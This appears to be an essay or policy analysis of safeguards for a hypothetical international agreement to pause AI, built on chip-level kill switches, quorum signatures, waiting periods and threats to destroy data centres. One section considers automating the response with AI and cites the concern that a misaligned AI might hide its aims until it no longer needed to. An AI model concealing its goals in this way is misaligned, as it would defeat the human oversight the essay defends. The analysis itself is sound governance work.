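Designers could build a quorum requirement into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a tamper-proof enclosure and a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip. The processor could enforce rules on the chip's use, and the power to change those rules could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. Early versions may have weaker security and support only simple rules.

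If a chip needs continue messages signed by *k* of *n* parties to keep running, then any *n* − *k* + 1 parties can stop it by refusing to sign. A chip that needs two signatures out of three stops when two parties refuse. The owner will always sign for its own chips, so both of its rivals must refuse. If any two of five parties are to be able to stop a chip, it must need four signatures, and an accidental failure at any two of the five message stations would also stop it.

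A quorum rule built into the chips would not prevent a country from destroying them by force. Under Plan A, Chinese troops could still reach the American data centres in Mongolia. Foreign sites provide a fallback if the codes fail, but they also allow a country to bypass a vote. An agreement that relied on a quorum would have to keep the chips out of any single rival's easy reach and give up that fallback.

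A second signature could also come from inside the same government. Kokotajlo suggested to 80,000 Hours that, if the United States gave its government power to regulate AI, the Supreme Court or a congressional committee could oversee the president's decisions. A similar check might work for orders to destroy chips, though he was not discussing those. If it stopped three-quarters of mistaken orders in each of the three countries, the 45% risk would fall to 14%, and no violator would gain a veto. But the other governments would struggle to confirm that the check was real, and China has no court or legislature that could overrule Xi Jinping.

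### Shared false evidence and loyal allies

The 1% figure for the two-of-three rule holds only if the three powers make mistakes independently. Plan A would make their mistakes less independent because every government would read the same public logs. A forged log or a fault in a common type of sensor could mislead two governments at once. Allies that exchange intelligence might also treat one false report as two separate confirmations.

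Suppose half of each power's 2% annual risk comes from false evidence that misleads all three at once, and the other half from its own mistakes. The ten-year risk under the two-of-three rule rises from about 1% to 10%. If any one power can act alone, the risk falls from 45% to 33%, because more of the mistakes coincide. Requiring a second signature therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about three instead of nearly 40.

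Separate evidence would restore some of the benefit. Scher and colleagues want the agreement to support independent American and Chinese efforts to verify compliance. Different companies could build the sensors, and each government could reach its own conclusion before hearing the other's. This would take more time, and frightened governments would probably call their allies before reaching a conclusion.

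The two-of-three rule also protects any violator that has one loyal ally, much as Russia has repeatedly used its veto in the UN Security Council to shield its ally Syria from action over chemical weapons. If the United States broke the agreement and Europe refused to vote against it, China could not lawfully respond. Europe might refuse even if it disapproved of the breach, because it hoped for a share of the results or wanted to keep its own chips running. If China expected this, it would have good reason to reject the rule, or to accept it and secretly keep a way to act alone.

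An international body of inspectors could at least settle simple facts, such as whether guards had turned inspectors away. Giving it the power to order destruction would be much harder. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that democracies other than the United States would have much influence in Plan A's international consortium, because China would object to the possibility of being outvoted. One reader in the same discussion worries instead that the most powerful members could agree among themselves to drop protections meant for everyone else. A body run by Washington and Beijing might act more readily against a third country's chips than against either of theirs.

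### When a third power catches up

In Forethought's example, where Europe has caught up in AI, the United States can destroy only some of Europe's data centres, and China can destroy the rest.

If Europe broke the agreement, an American attack alone might not slow it down much. If, as Kokotajlo guesses, ten times as much compute makes progress three times as fast, losing half of Europe's chips would lengthen a 36-day burst to about 50 days, and losing nine-tenths would lengthen it to 108 days. The United States would therefore need China to act as well. China might refuse because it feared retaliation or preferred a European lead to an American one. It might also join Europe in breaking the agreement, and the burst could then run in the European data centres that only China could reach.

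One remedy would be to make all European chips depend on messages from both the United States and China, so that either could stop them. The United States would then no longer need China's help to do so, as long as the locks worked. But Europe would be exposed to mistakes by two governments instead of one, which would raise its risk of a mistaken stop within ten years from 18% to 33%. After a real breach, the United States and China might also each wait for the other to act and face the retaliation.

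The arrangement becomes much more complicated as more countries catch up. If each power must be able to stop every other power's chips, two powers need two one-way links, three need six and five need 20. Each link needs its own codes or exposed sites and adds another way to stop chips by mistake or on purpose.

### Letting AI systems carry out the response

Because governments might hesitate to respond to a violation, Forethought suggests that, as the stock of chips grows, states program highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when the systems detect one. A violator could then no longer count on a new president or a long debate to prevent an attack.

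An automatic response would also save time. In the earlier example of secret training in 2033, the burst takes 36 days and China needs 39 to respond, including five to decide. Without those five days, China would finish on day 34, two days before the burst ends. By 2040 automation would help little against a secret burst, because noticing it would take far longer than the burst itself.

An automated system for ordering attacks would need a very low rate of false alarms. Checking 1,000 sites every hour for ten years would take about 88 million checks. To keep the chance of a mistaken attack below 1% over that period, the system could raise a false alarm in no more than about one check in nine billion, assuming independent errors. No test before deployment could establish such a rate, particularly against opponents who were trying to deceive the system. A third country that wanted the United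 States and China to harm each other would only have to deceive the system, because no official would be there to question the alarm.

An automatic mechanism would also need a precise definition of a violation. Software could detect that inspectors' cameras had gone dark or that someone had reconnected fast links at an inference site. It would be much harder to automate the judgement of whether an unfamiliar research method was dangerous, which experts would dispute too. A narrow definition would cause fewer mistakes, but violators would know exactly what to avoid. The automatic mechanism once proposed for Taiwan's chip factories would have had a clearer trigger, because an invasion is hard to mistake for anything else.

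Another objection to letting an AI order destruction is that governments would be pausing AI partly because they could not be sure that advanced systems were trustworthy. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to. Such a failure would be particularly bad in an AI that controlled the weapons aimed at other AIs' hardware. A simpler program would avoid some of this danger but would be easier to fool. According to Forethought, governments can only learn with time whether humans will hand over the decision.

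A more modest version would automate only the reversible step. If a site's inspection signals disappeared for a day, for example, the rival's computers could stop sending continue messages, and officials would then decide whether to restore or destroy the chips. A false alarm would interrupt computing for days, and a violator would still have to expect its chips to stop, even if the rival's officials were afraid to act.

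### The procedure Plan A leaves out

The critic's main complaint is that Plan A gives governments no way to settle disputes short of destruction. This also applies to disputes about which uses of compute to forbid. In the scenario, the consortium still makes sensible decisions, such as keeping publicly released AIs bad at AI research, extending verification to robots and at one point pausing progress in AI capabilities. The critic cannot tell whether this is a prediction or only a hope about how a group dominated by the strongest countries would decide.

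One author replied that countries would have to improvise case by case, and that the team might work more on designing a procedure later. The critic answered that the lack of structure would itself discourage governments from signing. Chinese officials, for instance, might fear that an unstable American president would be tempted by a quick, bloodless attack.

Like Wildeford and Delaney, the critic thinks AI lacks the clear warning signs of nuclear deterrence. The only sign of a dangerous AI project might be agreement among experts who notoriously disagree. A government that understood this would expect MACD to be used less often against such projects and more often for other reasons.

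Kokotajlo relies instead on the heavy losses that destruction would cause, which might well discourage a calm government from destroying chips over a tariff. But a frightened government would still not know what evidence was enough to justify destroying them, and the government it suspected would not know how to clear itself.

Without first agreeing on which research is dangerous, the parties could decide in advance how long a state has to readmit inspectors after a lockout, what records it must produce and what happens to its chips in the meantime. These rules would cover an open seizure fairly well. The parties would still end up bargaining in a dispute over continual learning, where everyone can see the research but they disagree about how dangerous it is.

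### What each safeguard costs

| Safeguard | Danger it reduces | Danger it increases |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling before destruction | Permanent loss after a mistake | Use in minor disputes; time for a violator to break the locks |
| Waiting period | Destruction after a false alarm | A fast burst finishing first |
| Evidence shared in advance | Invented breaches | Evasion by a violator that knows what others watch |
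| Reserves in cold storage | Total loss of AI services | Further progress by a violator on its reserve |
| Partial response | Punishment out of proportion to the breach | Too little delay; more frequent use |
| Crisis channel | Misunderstandings | Stalling by a violator |

Disabling chips before resorting to destruction probably gives the largest benefit. A one-week stop takes about 1/260 of a chip's five-year working life, so destroying new chips by mistake wastes as much hardware as about 260 mistaken one-week stops. Even if mistakes became 50 times as common because disabling is easier, owners would lose less hardware, though their customers would face many more interruptions.

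The difference suggests separate rules for stopping chips and destroying them. Any one of the three powers could stop a rival's chips for a week, but two would have to agree to destroy them. If mistakes were independent, there would be a 45% chance of at least one mistaken stop within ten years but only about a 1% chance of mistaken destruction. Requiring a second power's agreement would also make a surprise attack harder, giving governments less reason to strike first out of fear.

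A waiting period gives officials time to discover their mistakes. If they cleared up half of the remaining false alarms every two days, a six-day wait would remove seven-eighths of them. When any of three powers can act alone, the ten-year risk of mistaken destruction would fall from 45% to about 7%. In the 2033 example, China's response to an open seizure would take 15 days instead of nine, still well within the 36-day burst. By 2040 the six-day wait would be longer than the burst, unless research needs more time than that however many chips it has, as a reader objected to Forethought. The parties could avoid most of this problem by keeping the chips switched off during the wait.

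If governments shared in advance what they would accept as proof, it would be harder for a state to invent a breach later. Each government could publish the signs that would justify a stop but keep some of its sensors and other sources secret, so that a violator could not be sure what it had to hide. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also want states to announce the steps of escalation, which would give a violator the chance to back down before the most severe steps.

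Disabling only some of a violator's chips works better as a warning than as a way to stop a burst. Under Kokotajlo's rule, disabling half of the chips would delay a violator by only two weeks in 2033, and disabling 99% would still let it finish in less than 11 months. But in a trade dispute, a government may want only a small stop. The parties could discourage such misuse by requiring compensation for any stop that inspectors later found unjustified.

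Reserve chips in cold storage would keep hospitals and banks running if chips were destroyed by mistake, and a government with this protection would be more willing to punish a real breach. But a violator could also use the reserves to continue its project. Stocking them with inference-only chips would remove most of that danger. The reserves would then need replacing as AI services changed, and they could no longer restore the balance in training compute that existed before the agreement.

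The incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026 could help with an unexplained stop, since a call might reveal that a broken cable caused it. The channel would be more useful if it carried meter readings and network records from engineers as well as assurances from officials. A violator could also use the channel to stall, so the rival should not have to keep sending continue messages during the talks.

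This leaves open what should happen if the parties still disagree when a one-week stop ends. If the chips restart automatically, a violator loses only a week. If they stay off, any one government can shut down a rival's economy indefinitely, and requiring a second signature protects little more than the hardware.

One compromise would restore the chips' ability to serve customers but keep the fast links between them cut until inspectors returned. A government in a trade dispute would then lose most of its leverage after a week, while a violator still could not start a large training run. The violator could still use existing models for research, however. The compromise also depends on chip-level controls that engineers have not yet built.
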